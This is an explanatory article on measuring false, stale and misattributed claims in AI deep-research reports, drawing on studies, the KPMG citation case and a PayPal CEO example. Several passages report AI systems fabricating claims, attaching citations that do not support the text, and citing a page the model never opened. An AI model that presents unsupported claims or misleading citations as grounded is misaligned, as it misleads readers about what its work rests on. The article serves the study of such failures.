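# Measuring False and Out-of-Date Claims in AI-Generated Research Reports

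## What an AI research report is and what counts as a hallucination

A deep research system is an AI system that searches the web over many steps and writes a long, cited report. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and several Chinese companies offer such systems. Each combines a search engine with a large language model, a program that learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. People ask these systems for market analyses, policy briefs and surveys of scientific literature, then use the claims in their own work. Some of those claims were never true, and others stopped being true before the system wrote them down. Measuring how often this happens requires knowing where the sentences in a report come from. It also requires deciding what counts as an error, because researchers use the word "hallucination" for several different things.

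### How the system produces a report

*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four parts. In query planning, the model breaks the user's question into smaller ones that it can search for. In information acquisition, it sends out those queries and filters the results. In memory management, it keeps, revises and drops notes, since a long search turns up more text than the model can usefully hold at once. In answer generation, it writes the report and attaches citations. The model goes through this loop many times, and its early findings shape its later searches.

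Retrieval means fetching outside text and giving it to a model before it writes. Earlier retrieval systems always searched a prepared collection once and then answered. A deep research system chooses its own searches and decides when it has enough information.

According to OpenAI's help page *Deep research in ChatGPT*, the system first proposes a research plan, which the user can edit. At the end, it provides a report, a list of the sources it used and an activity history. Developers receive a more detailed log, which OpenAI's developer guide says includes separate web actions such as searching, opening a page and finding text within a page.

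A search returns a list of results, each usually with a snippet, the line or two of text shown under a page's title. The model has to open the page to read the rest. It can write a claim from the snippet alone, but a snippet can easily lack the date, or a qualification that appears two paragraphs down. *DeepFact* (2026), a study of automatic fact-checkers for research reports, found that a checker relying on snippets judged 52.5% of claims correctly, compared with 69.1% for one that did its own deep research, because the evidence for such claims is often spread across a document. The result concerns checkers, but a model that writes from snippets alone is in much the same position.

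The model also draws on what it learned in training, which ends at the training cutoff, the date of its latest training text. *Survey on Factuality in Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case in which ChatGPT, whose knowledge then ended in September 2021, was asked when Russia attacked Kyiv and replied that no attack had happened. Search should correct this, but the old knowledge can still influence what the model writes. So a sentence in the finished report may rest on a page the model opened, a search snippet, something it learned in training years earlier, or nothing. The reader sees the same confident prose in every case, often with a citation.

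### What the word covers

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it described output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Researchers working on automatic summaries then used it for any passage that the original document did not support, even a true one. Once people began asking chatbots questions without attaching a document, there was no source to compare the answers with, and the word's meaning shifted towards "fluent but factually wrong".

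Liu and colleagues illustrate the confusion over definitions with a model that has been given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. A user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries might call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies question answering might call it correct. Liu and colleagues argue that every definition rests on three choices, usually unstated: what serves as the reference for truth, how much of it the model has access to, and which source takes precedence when two disagree. Once those choices are made, an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false according to the reference.

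On this account, a study can call many things hallucinations as long as it names its reference, and recent usage is similarly broad. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes "factuality hallucinations", which conflict with world knowledge, from "faithfulness hallucinations", which conflict with the prompt or the supplied text. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) extends the word to agents, models that act over several steps with tools, and includes invented premises in a plan, made-up tool names and misread tool results.

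Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) argue in *HalluLens* that hallucination should be defined narrowly and that it has been confused with factuality. They define factuality as whether the output matches the world, which must be judged against an authority outside the model. Hallucination concerns whether the output is consistent with what the model had access to, meaning its training data and its input. They call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it conflicts with the input, and *extrinsic* if it is inconsistent with the training data and the input can neither confirm nor refute it.

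Suppose a user asks in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics, and a model with a cutoff of September 2023 gives Tokyo 2021. The answer is wrong because Paris hosted the Games that summer, but Bang and colleagues do not count it as a hallucination because it matches the model's training data. Another user asks about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and the model produces an answer praising its unique collections. This is an extrinsic hallucination because nothing in the training data could have supplied that answer.

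They argue for the separation partly because the two faults need different fixes. A model that invents bookstores needs training to decline to answer. If a model's information ends in 2023, it needs newer information, because training it to decline more often would not teach it who hosted the Games. A single score for both faults would not show which fix had worked.

One drawback of Bang and colleagues' definition is that text does not count as hallucinated if any part of the training data supports it, so a model can repeat a hoax from an obscure forum in that data without hallucinating. Another is that outsiders cannot search the training data. Bang and colleagues worked around this by drawing questions from Wikipedia, which is presumably in most models' training data, and by inventing names that cannot be in any model's. Neither method works well for a deep research report, which draws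 on whatever pages the live web offered that day. An evaluator can see the report, the pages it cites and perhaps the activity log. These are often enough to show that a claim is false or that a cited page does not support it, but rarely enough to show that the model had no basis for the claim at all.

It helps, then, to hold three terms apart. A *hallucination* is content without basis in what the model received or had learned, which is close to Bang and colleagues' usage. A *factual error* is a claim that does not match the world at the time it refers to, whatever the cause. *Faithfulness* is agreement between a claim and a particular source, such as the page that a report cites for it. Faithfulness and truth can come apart in both directions:

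| Host of the 2024 Olympics on the page | Host in the report | Faithful to the page? | True? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | Paris | Yes | Yes |
| Cape Town | Cape Town | Yes | No |
| Cape Town | Paris | No | Yes |
| Paris | Madrid | No | No |

The Cape Town page is an example from Bang and colleagues, who label the reply "Paris" an intrinsic hallucination even though it is true. Under the definition above, the reply is unfaithful but not a hallucination, provided the model learned about Paris in training.

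The number of hallucinations found in a report depends on whether claims are checked against their cited sources or against the facts. Suppose a report makes 100 claims: 80 are faithful to their source and true, 6 are faithful but false, 9 are unfaithful but true, and 5 are neither faithful nor true. Someone who checks each claim against its cited page will find 14 failures, while someone who checks each claim against the facts will find 11. Only 5 claims fail both checks.

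The Tokyo answer would fall in the Cape Town–Cape Town row because it is faithful to its source but false now. But it was once true, and out-of-date claims like it need their own category. Wang and colleagues had already listed outdated information separately from hallucination in 2023. Their four-way table is a poor guide to errors, though, because its category for output that is non-factual but not hallucinated includes incomplete answers and replies of "I don't know", which are not false.

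*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks the claims of deep research systems against the pages they retrieved, which an evaluator can inspect, rather than against their training data. It calls a claim *fabricated* if nothing in the recorded evidence supports it, and *misattributed* if the cited page does not support it but another retrieved page does. On 100 tasks chosen or built to provoke hallucinations, OpenAI's system fabricated 14.6% of its claims and Salesforce's 10.6%. Adding misattributed claims reverses the order, with 22.1% for OpenAI and 32.0% for Salesforce.

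None of these percentages measures whether claims are true. A "fabricated" claim may be something correct that the model learned in training, and a supported claim may repeat a mistake on the page that supports it. Zhan and colleagues also count it as hallucination when the model neglects relevant evidence, departs from the user's instructions, or builds on earlier errors, though none of these necessarily leaves a false sentence in the report. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes citations to sources that do not exist from citations to real sources that do not support the text.

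### The size of the checking task

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how organisations use AI agents. GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text and false references, examined the report's 45 citations. GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* found that 5 accurately identify a real source, 28 attach a paraphrased title or invented details to a real source, and 12 are too vague to trace. Of the 33 citations that GPTZero could match to a likely source, it marked 14 as not supporting the text and 7 as supporting it only in part. One of those 7 involved user figures for the medical booking company Doctolib that seemed to date from 2022. The Financial Times verified the inaccuracies in June 2026, in an article also published as Swissinfo's *KPMG report contained AI hallucinations on benefits of . . . AI*. The bank UBS called the account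 of its AI agents "factually incorrect", and KPMG took the report off its websites while it investigated. By then trade publications and a large Czech newspaper had already repeated its findings. GPTZero inferred from the pattern of errors that an AI tool had produced them, but KPMG's statement did not confirm this. GPTZero had also written that around half of the claims resting on the 45 citations appeared fake or misattributed, which Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI* misreported as about half of all the claims in KPMG's report.

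Forty-five citations is not many for a deep research system. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) used an AI agent to extract checkable statements (those with numbers, dates or names) from 100 reports by each of nine systems. The averages ranged from 25 statements per report for DeepSeek to 87 for Gemini. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (2026) puts the typical number of in-text citations at 74 to 78 per report for Asta, a tool that writes reports from scientific papers. Zhan and colleagues divided the text more finely and got a higher count, about 8,800 units from 20 research runs, or some 440 per run, though these include the systems' plans and intermediate findings. Longer reports also have room for more claims, and Google's *Deep Research preview* gives an output limit of 65,536 tokens (word fragments), which is on the order of 50,000 English words. An ordinary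 report therefore holds several dozen claims if only checkable statements are counted, while a long one can hold hundreds.

If a reader needs five minutes to find and read the evidence for one claim, checking 87 claims takes a little over seven hours, and checking 440 takes more than 36. OpenAI says its system may take tens of minutes to produce a report. Few readers will spend a working day checking a report they ordered to save time.

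Many studies therefore use a second language model as a judge, which reads a claim and some evidence and returns a verdict. These judges do well on narrow questions. Bang and colleagues' judge was right on 95.6% of the short answers in their validation, where it had a reference answer to compare with. Open claims from research reports are harder to judge. The judge in *DeepResearchEval* agreed with human experts on 73% of 80 statements. A human expert, with AI help, rechecked 20 disputed statements and found that the judge had been right on 70% of them, so the experts' verdicts also contained errors. So an evaluator has to estimate how many of a report's claims are false, how many are out of date, and how many nobody can settle, using fallible verdicts on the claims that someone has managed to check.

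## Telling a false statement from an out-of-date one

The payments company PayPal changed its chief executive (CEO) in early 2026. Alex Chriss held the post until 2 February, Jamie Miller filled in for the rest of the month, and Enrique Lores took over on 1 March. The sentence "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal" is therefore true in a report written in January 2026 and false in one written that August. Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) use this example in *Retrieved but Not Read*. In a prompt dated 8 August 2026, they asked an AI model with web search whether the sentence was accurate, and it answered that it was. To judge whether the model was right, a checker needs to know both what the sentence says and the date it refers to.

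### A statement and its time

A claim consists of a statement and the time at which the statement is supposed to be true. Here, the statement is that Chriss is CEO of PayPal, and its validity interval is the period during which it is true. The 2026 dates below come from PayPal's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), which the company filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

| CEO of PayPal | Validity interval |
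| --- | --- |
| Alex Chriss | 2023 to 2 February 2026 |
| Jamie Miller (interim) | 2 February to 1 March 2026 |
| Enrique Lores | from 1 March 2026 |

The checker first determines what time the claim refers to. If the claim gives a date, the checker uses that date. If the claim is undated and in the present tense, the checker should use the report date, because readers will take the claim to describe the world on that date. The checker then finds the statement's validity interval and sees whether the time falls inside it.

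Let *t* be the time the claim is about, *R* the report date, and *V* the set of all times at which the statement is true. The claim is true if *t* is in *V*, and otherwise it is a factual error. It is a stale claim if *t* = *R*, *R* is not in *V*, and *V* contains some time before *R*. A stale claim is therefore a factual error that presents something as current when it is no longer true.

In a report from August 2026, "Alex Chriss is CEO" is out of date. "Alex Chriss was CEO in January 2026" is true and will stay true, because it specifies a date. "David Dorman is CEO" is false and was never true. A system might still write it because Dorman became chair of PayPal's board on the day Chriss lost his job.

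The checker has to compare each claim with the facts on the report date, even when working months later. Someone who checks a January report in August will find that Enrique Lores is PayPal's CEO, and may mark "Alex Chriss is CEO" as wrong even though it was true when the system wrote it. The same search will lead the checker to wrongly pass "Enrique Lores is CEO" in a report of 10 February, when the claim was false because Miller was running the company.

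| Situation | Example | Report date | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never true | "David Dorman is CEO" | August 2026 | Factual error |
| Stopped being true before the report date | "Alex Chriss is CEO" | August 2026 | Factual error: stale |
| Stopped being true only afterwards | "Alex Chriss is CEO" | January 2026 | No error |
| Not true until after the report date | "Enrique Lores is CEO" | 10 February 2026 | Factual error: premature |
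| Right fact, wrong date | "Lores became CEO on 3 February 2026" | August 2026 | Factual error: misdated |
| No clear time | "CEO: Alex Chriss", in a table of 2025 results | August 2026 | Undated |

The table entry in the last row could mean that Chriss was CEO in 2025, which is true, or that he is CEO now, which is stale. When a claim has no clear time, the checker can try each reasonable reading. The claim passes if it is true on all of them, fails if it is false on all of them, and goes in a separate class if the readings disagree. Classifying these disputed claims any other way can change the result noticeably. Suppose that 6 of a report's 100 claims are clearly stale and another 5 are undated in this way. The report's stale rate is 6% if the checker reads the undated claims as being about the past, and 11% if the checker reads them as being about the present.

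Dates also need enough precision. "Chriss was CEO in February 2026" is true only for 1 February and part of 2 February. A checker who works in whole months would have to accept both Chriss and Miller as CEO for February. That is harmless in a history of the company, but an account of who approved a decision on 20 February could name the wrong CEO and still pass the check.

A claim becomes out of date on the day it stops being true, even if its replacement only becomes true later. Walters and colleagues describe the August answer as five months out of date, counting from the day Lores started as CEO. Chriss had stopped being CEO four weeks before that, so the answer was six months out of date.

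Some statements go out of date and later become true again. *The Dawn After the Dark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives "The present president of the United States is Donald Trump" as an example of an outdated answer, because Joe Biden was president at the time. The statement has been true again since January 2025, so a checker who relied on that example today would mark a correct claim as out of date.

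A system can also avoid stale claims by dating each one. In an example from Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT's reply about the attack on Kyiv gave the date of the model's last update, and the reply is true as of that date. It is still a bad answer, because the user wanted to know about something that happened in 2022. The fault is an omission, which an evaluator who counts only false claims will miss. A dated claim can still be stale if it contains words such as "latest", "still" or "so far", which refer to the present. For example, a report of August 2026 that calls Chriss's appointment in 2023 PayPal's "latest change of CEO" makes a stale claim despite the date.

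### When a fact holds and when it becomes known

Database designers have dealt with this problem for decades, because a payroll or a land register must keep track of things that change. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson et al., 1998) distinguishes two times. The *valid time* of a fact is the time when it is true in the world. Its *transaction time*, or recorded time, is the time during which the database holds it as current. Valid time can lie in the future, as when a company enters next month's prices today, but recorded time cannot, and nobody can alter it afterwards. The distinction is now part of the SQL standard for databases, and *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) applies it to the stored notes of AI agents.

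The date on which a fact first appeared in a reliable public source can serve as its recorded time, even though the web is not a single database. For example, PayPal's board made its decisions on 2 February, and the company announced them the next day.

| Fact | Holds from | Public from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chriss is no longer CEO | 2 February | 3 February |
| Miller is interim CEO | 2 February | 3 February |
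| Lores is CEO | 1 March | 3 February |

Chriss's departure became public a day after it took effect, and Lores's appointment became public almost a month before he started. A report generated late on 2 February that named Chriss as CEO was already wrong, but no search could have corrected it. A report generated a week later that named Lores as CEO was also wrong, but that error was avoidable because the announcement gave his starting date.

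Whether a claim is true therefore depends on its valid time, while recorded time helps to show whether the system could have found the correct information. An evaluator who wants to compare systems fairly may exclude errors that the system could not have avoided by checking public sources. Those errors still matter to a reader who acts on the report, for example by asking the wrong person to sign a contract as CEO.

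*Temporal Patterns* (Fowler, 2005) gives an example in which the record is wrong twice. An employee earns $100 a day from 1 January, and on 25 February the company runs its payroll at that rate. On 15 March it learns that the rate had risen to $211 on 15 February, and on 26 March it adjusts the payroll accordingly. On 4 April it learns that the rate since 15 February had actually been $255.

Both payroll runs used a wrong rate, but for different reasons. The $100 rate had been true for six weeks before the raise, so on 25 February it was out of date. The $211 rate was never true, though the company believed it for about three weeks. The two cases look alike to a checker that only compares old records with new ones, because in each a later entry replaced an earlier one. They differ in whether the pay rate itself changed or only what the company knew about it.

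Wikidata, the open database that supplies facts to Wikipedia, has rules for this distinction. Editors give a former value, such as a past CEO, a start date and an end date. They mark a value as "deprecated" if it is an error, or if it was "never correct, but was at some point thought to be". Wikidata's term for that last group is "outdated knowledge", which is almost the opposite of what most AI researchers mean by "outdated". Researchers who draw test questions from Wikidata should use the end dates to find stale values and leave out the deprecated ones.

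News reports can get an event right but its valid time wrong. SiliconANGLE's *PayPal appoints HP boss Enrique Lores as CEO after disappointing quarter* (2026), published on 3 February, reported that Chriss had left PayPal that day. According to the filing, he had stopped being CEO the day before and was due to remain an employee until 2 March to help with the handover. Estrada (2026), in Fortune on 4 February, wrote that Chriss "is stepping down". PayPal's (2026) press release announcing the change gives no date for his departure. A report that repeated SiliconANGLE's date would contain a misdated claim, while one that said "in early February" would be correct. An evaluator has to decide in advance whether a one-day error counts, because the answer depends on what the report is for.

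### Cases that strain the test

The PayPal case is easy in one respect, because a company's CEO is whoever it has appointed, and a document shows when the appointment began. Many claims in research reports are about things that people estimate, recommend or predict, and it may be hard to tell what the validity interval applies to in these cases.

Suppose a statistics office announces in April that the economy grew by 0.6% in the first quarter, then revises the figure to 0.2% in June. A report in August still gives 0.6%. Whether the 0.6% claim is false or stale depends on whether the sentence is about the economy or the office's estimate. The first quarter ended before either announcement, so the revision did not change how much the economy grew. If the revised figure is right, "the economy grew by 0.6% in the first quarter" was never true, like Fowler's $211. "The office's current estimate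 is 0.6%" was true from April until the June revision, so in August it is stale.

Most reports do not make this clear and just state that growth was 0.6%. Read literally, that claim was never true. Many evaluators will nevertheless want to know that the system used an old release, since its developer could fix that. They can record the claim as false and add a note that it matches a withdrawn estimate. They would be wise to use the same note every time, as the 0.2% may itself be revised before anyone checks the report again.

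Whether a medical claim is stale or was never true can depend on why the advice changed. Suppose a health agency recommended an antibiotic for an infection in 2021 and withdrew the recommendation in May 2026. In August, the claim "the agency recommends this antibiotic" is stale whatever the agency's reasons were. The claim "this antibiotic cures the infection" is stale if the drug once worked but the bacteria have become resistant. If a better trial showed that the drug had never worked, the claim was never true. Walters and colleagues avoid most of this difficulty by taking 62 of their 225 test facts from changes to US drug labels. A label's wording changes on a known date, even when the drug's effect on a patient does not.

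When a scientific finding is refuted, there are usually several claims to judge. "A 2019 trial found that the drug shortened the illness" remains true after a larger trial finds no effect, if the first trial did report that result. "The drug shortens the illness" was never true, if the larger trial is right. "The best available evidence shows that the drug shortens the illness" was arguably true until the larger trial appeared, and is now out of date. A report that mentions only the 2019 trial contains no false sentence but will mislead its reader, and a count of errors will miss this omission.

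A forecast is current only until it is withdrawn or replaced. SiliconANGLE reported that PayPal scrapped its 2027 financial guidance on the day it announced the new CEO. A report that presents the old guidance as PayPal's current expectation is stale, even though no new figure replaced it. Presenting a forecast as a result is a different error. If a company predicts in February that its sales will reach $10 billion for the year, and a report in August states that they did, the claim is premature. It remains an error even if the company later hits its target, because there were no full-year sales to report in August.

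Li and colleagues' other example of an outdated answer fails their own requirement that such an answer was once correct. Asked who won the 2022 football World Cup, a model replied that France won the match 4–2 and took its second title. France won the 2018 final by that score, but Argentina won in 2022, so the claim that France won the 2022 World Cup was never true. The model may well have answered this way because its training data ended before the 2022 final, but the answer would still be false rather than outdated.

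An old article with a new date can mislead even a careful system. Suppose a business website republishes a 2025 profile of Chriss and dates it July 2026, and a report written in August cites it for "Alex Chriss is CEO". The claim is stale regardless of the date on the page, but the false date matters in deciding who is at fault. If the report also states that "in July 2026, CEO Alex Chriss described his plans", it gives a real event the wrong date, and the checker should mark that statement as misdated.

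A more practical difficulty is that the checker may not know whether a change announced a few days before a report has taken effect. According to Reuters' *PayPal names Claire Bramley as chief financial officer* (2026), PayPal said on 20 November 2026 that it had named Bramley to succeed Jamie Miller as chief financial officer. Suppose a report dated 25 November still gives Miller as chief financial officer. The Reuters story says that another new executive would join at the end of the month, but gives no starting date for Bramley. The checker can't assume she started when the appointment was announced, since Lores's appointment became public nearly four weeks before he started. Until the checker finds Bramley's starting date, "Jamie Miller is chief financial officer" is an unverifiable claim.

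Some evaluators may prefer to allow a grace period because search engines need time to pick up new pages. This is reasonable if they report the rate with the grace period separately. If 6 out of 100 claims are out of date, and 2 of those became so in the week before the report, a one-week grace period lowers the rate from 6% to 4%, but the reader still gets all 6 wrong statements.

### Is an out-of-date claim a hallucination?

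Researchers disagree about whether out-of-date statements count as hallucinations, and the disagreement affects published error rates. Li and colleagues divided factual hallucinations into six types. One type, "outdatedness hallucination", covers content that was "correct at some point in the past". *HAD* (2025) defines hallucination more broadly, as output that seems credible but is factually incorrect or unfaithful to the context. This includes out-of-date statements, since they are factually incorrect. *HACK* (2025) notes that several other classifications deal with out-of-date training data or web pages.

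As their Olympics example showed, Bang and colleagues do not count an out-of-date answer as a hallucination if it matches the training data. Wang and colleagues also distinguish the two, but they use "outdated information" in two senses. Their definitions apply it to claims that newer knowledge has superseded, while their table of errors lists it as a cause, along with others such as faulty reasoning. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) adopts a classification that treats outdated information only as a cause of hallucination, not as a type of it.

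None of these has become standard. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds that "hallucination" still lacks a consensus definition and that most papers report one error rate for all types of error. Readers therefore cannot tell how much of, say, a 14% hallucination rate would disappear if the system had more recent information.

The choice can change which kind of error appears to be the main problem. In a hypothetical report with 100 claims, 86 are true, 5 were never true, 6 were once true, and 3 are statistics that have since been revised. Under the broad definition in *HAD*, the hallucination rate is 14%. An evaluator who separates the errors by time and reads the revised statistics literally, as never true, finds 8 claims that were never true and 6 that are stale, and would conclude that the system's main problem is falsehood. An evaluator who treats replaced estimates as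 stale finds 5 that were never true and 9 that are stale, and would conclude that the main problem is old information.

The broad definition suits someone who only needs to know how much of a report is wrong. For a doctor looking up a dose, for example, a wrong answer is just as dangerous if it used to be right. Separate counts are more useful for improving a system or choosing between two, since the two faults need different fixes. Reporting them separately also loses no information, because readers can add them together, whereas splitting a combined count would require checking the claims again.

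A classification with a category for outdated claims still needs a checker that can recognise them. Li and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to judge each statement from its training knowledge alone, and its verdicts matched those of human annotators in 91.5% to 94.7% of cases, depending on the subject. But a model used this way cannot account for changes after its training ended. A model trained on data up to 2025 would accept a statement that Chriss is PayPal's chief executive and reject one that names Lores. High agreement on a set of mostly stable facts is therefore weak evidence of how well such a model would judge claims about recent changes.

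Bang and colleagues' definition has a different problem, which is that it depends on how the claim came about. In the August 2026 report that states "Alex Chriss is the CEO of PayPal", the model may have learned this in training and never looked it up, or it may have copied it from an old page. In both cases the claim agrees with something the model had access to, so it is not a hallucination in their sense. But the model may also have opened a page that named Lores and written Chriss anyway, which would contradict its input and count as an intrinsic hallucination. A model may also make up a number, such as an interest rate of 4%, that happens to match last year's rate, in which case the claim was once true even though the model had no basis for it.

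All of these produce the same sentence in the report. Even a citation does not show which one occurred, because the model could have added it after deciding what to write. In the PayPal test, the model cited an outdated article on the company's own website, and only the log of its actions shows that it had not opened any of the 18 results its search returned.

The same applies to claims that were never true. If a report dates Chriss's departure to 3 February, the model may have invented the date or taken it from SiliconANGLE. An evaluator who has only the finished report and reliable evidence about PayPal can therefore establish that a claim is stale or misdated, or that it was never true, but can't tell whether it is also a hallucination without checking what the model read.

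## Fixing the dates, the questions and the evidence before the test

Once the report is written, it is hard to get evidence of what the model read, because pages and search results change, sometimes within minutes. The evaluator therefore has to decide what to record, starting with the dates, before asking the system for a report.

### Three dates

The report date is the day the system generates the report, and the evaluation date is the day someone checks it. The prompt may state a third date, because a language model has no access to today's date unless someone supplies it. Walters and colleagues supplied it in their August prompt about PayPal.

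These dates can conflict. If an evaluator reuses the August prompt in late November with live search, the report may mention Claire Bramley's appointment at PayPal. That is ordinary news on the day of the search, but nobody could have known about it on the date in the prompt. With live search, the simplest solution is to put the actual report date in the prompt.

A year alone is too vague to date a test question. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) told models to answer some questions "as of" a given year, and to use the end of that year when a question needed a precise date. PayPal had three CEOs in 2026, and no public source in January could have shown who would be CEO in December.

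A checker who compares a report with facts from a later date can count errors that the system never made and miss errors it did make. Suppose a system writes a report with 100 claims on 10 February 2026. Five are wrong on that day: 3 were never true, 1 is stale, and 1 is premature because it treats a tax rate that starts in April as already in force. On 10 May, a checker compares the report with that day's facts. By then another 8 claims have stopped being true, including "Jamie Miller is PayPal's interim CEO". The checker marks all 8 as wrong and passes the claim about the tax rate.

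| Verdict | Using the facts of 10 February | Using the facts of 10 May |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never true | 3 | 3 |
| Stale | 1 | 9 |
| Premature | 1 | 0 |
| All errors | 5 | 12 |

The error rate has risen from 5% to 12% although the report is the same, and the system now appears to have a serious problem with old information. A delay in checking can also distort comparisons between systems. If the evaluator checks one system's reports within a week and another's after three months, the second system will look less reliable even if the two are equally good.

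### Keeping later pages out of the check

To judge whether a claim was true on 10 February, the checker needs evidence about that day. A page from May can supply it, for instance a company history that gives each CEO's starting date. But if a page describes the situation in May without giving dates, the checker may assume that the description also applied in February. A page from May also cannot show whether the system could have avoided an error in February.

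Search engines are bad at restricting results to pages from before the report date. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested their date filters in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, using forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. They searched Google for pages from before the day each question opened, and had an AI judge check about 100 pages per question for later information. For 71% of the 393 questions, at least one page contained a major clue to the outcome, and for 41% at least one page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were 81% and 55%.

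The later information got in by several routes. A database of missile launches first published in 2017 had entries up to 2023. A 2016 article had nothing newer in its main text, but a list of related articles beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another page was marked as last updated in 2020 but mentioned that Finland had joined NATO in 2023, so checking the date on the page would not have helped. Omissions can also reveal later information, since a timeline of conflict between the US and Iran that runs to 2025 and lists no war makes it fairly clear that there was none.

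El Lahib and colleagues found later information in 46% of the pages Google returned for questions from 2021, but in only 27% for questions from 2025. Leaks may still be common when a checker looks back only three months. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) collected search results in September 2026 for questions due to close within two weeks, then repeated the searches once the outcomes were known. Despite date filters, the new results virtually stated the outcome for up to 92% of the questions. The rate should be lower for an ordinary report, because these questions were about events that the news was about to cover.

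Date filters also discard useful evidence because they drop undated pages. Tao and colleagues instead use the time of retrieval as the cutoff. If a search returned a page on 14 September, its contents were public by then, whatever date the page shows. This works only if the evaluator saves the page when it is retrieved. When Tao and colleagues miss a scheduled collection, they record it as missing rather than trying to reconstruct it later.

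### Live search or frozen pages

An evaluator can let the system search the live web, as it does in ordinary use, or give it a frozen collection of pages. Live search is realistic, but search results change, so nobody can repeat the test exactly. *DR Tulu* (2025), which presents an openly available deep research model, includes a small experiment in which researchers sent 100 queries to Google twice. The two sets of top ten results had an average of 7.7 items in common when the searches were almost simultaneous and 6.0 when they were a week apart. After a week, only 2.9 of the shared items had kept the same rank.

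Changes in the search results do not necessarily change the verdicts. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) reports a similar repeat of its searches after three months. It measures overlap as the number of pages found in both lists divided by the number of distinct pages across the two, so two lists of three that share two pages score 0.5. The top three results scored 0.47 on one set of questions and 0.40 on another. The error rate of an AI judge using the new pages still stayed below its target, which suggests that many of the replacement pages were about as good as the old ones. However, the questions came from general-knowledge tests, and replacement pages are more likely to matter when the facts are changing.

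The choice of search tool can matter more than the day. On the 144 questions about fast-changing facts that Hu and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 answered 70.1% correctly with OpenAI's own search tool, 48.6% with no search and 36.1% with DuckDuckGo. A score for "GPT-5.4 with search" therefore means little unless the evaluator names the tool. Even the name may not be enough, because a search service can change how it ranks pages without announcing a new version. For this reason, *VistaHop* (2026), a test of searches that start from images, records the query and time of each search and the rank, address, title and snippet of every result.

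A frozen collection removes this variation. For *DR³-Eval*, Xie, Xiong and colleagues (2026) built a separate collection for each of 100 research tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Starting from files supplied by volunteers, they had a model propose search terms and saved up to 100 results for each term. They sorted the pages into three groups: supportive pages, which contain the evidence needed for the task; distractors, which look relevant but are out of date, one-sided or inaccurate; and noise pages, which come from searches on side topics. They wrote the question last, basing it on the supportive pages so that the collection was certain to contain an answer.

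Each collection comes in five sizes, from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens, and the largest holds about 465 pages on average. All five contain every supportive page, so the larger ones add only distractors and noise. Claude Sonnet 4's overall score fell from 70.7 with 64,000 tokens to 65.6 with 512,000, and the share of necessary documents it cited fell from 64.7% to 48.5%. In a trial on 20 tasks, removing the distractors improved every model's score. The difficulty of a frozen test therefore depends heavily on which misleading pages its builders include.

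Xie and colleagues also gave two models live web search on some of the English tasks. The overall scores changed by less than one point, and the share of claims supported by citations (which they call "factual accuracy") changed by at most 1.3 points. They conclude that the frozen pages are a reliable substitute for live search. That holds for the overall scores, but one of the models, Qwen3-235B, cited 36.3% of the necessary documents with the frozen pages and 28.0% with live search. Its overall score barely changed because it did better on other measures with live search.

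In *Deep Research Bench*, Bosse, Evans and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison of the live web and frozen pages, using 11 models and 89 tasks, with thousands of saved pages per task. The models ranked much the same on both. The paper warns that a frozen collection can be too easy, because its builders can predict the route to the right answer better than the many routes to wrong ones. In its results, however, nine of the eleven models scored lower with frozen pages, possibly because the collection lacked pages they needed. For example, o3 scored 0.51 on the live web and 0.46 on the frozen pages. Evaluators can therefore use frozen pages to rank systems with some confidence, but should not treat the scores as estimates of performance on the live web.

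When a test uses frozen pages, the report date must be the date of the freeze, and the prompt should state it. Otherwise a system that reads pages from May and writes in December will present May's facts as current, and the checker will count as errors any changes the system could not have discovered. Bosse and colleagues also point out that newer models may have learned about events after the freeze. A model trained in the summer of 2026 might name Lores as PayPal's CEO even though every page in a January collection names Chriss. They expect to replace their collection periodically for this reason.

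A fixed collection also goes out of date as the web changes. *Still Fresh?* (2026) compares copies of software documentation and code from October 2024 and October 2025. In that year, the main repository of LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications, shrank from 11,037 documents to 3,628, and the number that helped answer the test questions fell from 2,000 to 921. A system that does well on the 2024 copy has shown that it can search the documents as they were before these changes.

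Commercial products often can't be tested on frozen pages because they come with their own search. Bosse and colleagues could test such products only on the live web. The evaluator can then run the system live and archive the pages straight away, but this will usually leave gaps. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) could automatically archive only 39 of the 87 official medical pages behind their test. For the others they kept the address and a note of what had happened. Some products also hide their search results. Google's Gemini models did so in the tests by Hu and colleagues, who had to send Gemini's searches through an OpenAI model to see what came back. If the results are hidden, the evaluator can at least archive every page the report cites.

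### Questions whose answers change

Many tests check a system's claims against an answer key, which can go out of date just as a report can. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined five popular tests of factual knowledge published between 2017 and 2023. They picked out the questions whose answers can change and searched for the correct answers as of 19 July 2025. Depending on the test, between 24% and 64% of the key's answers to those questions were out of date. One key gave China as the most populous country, so a model that correctly answered "India" would be marked wrong.

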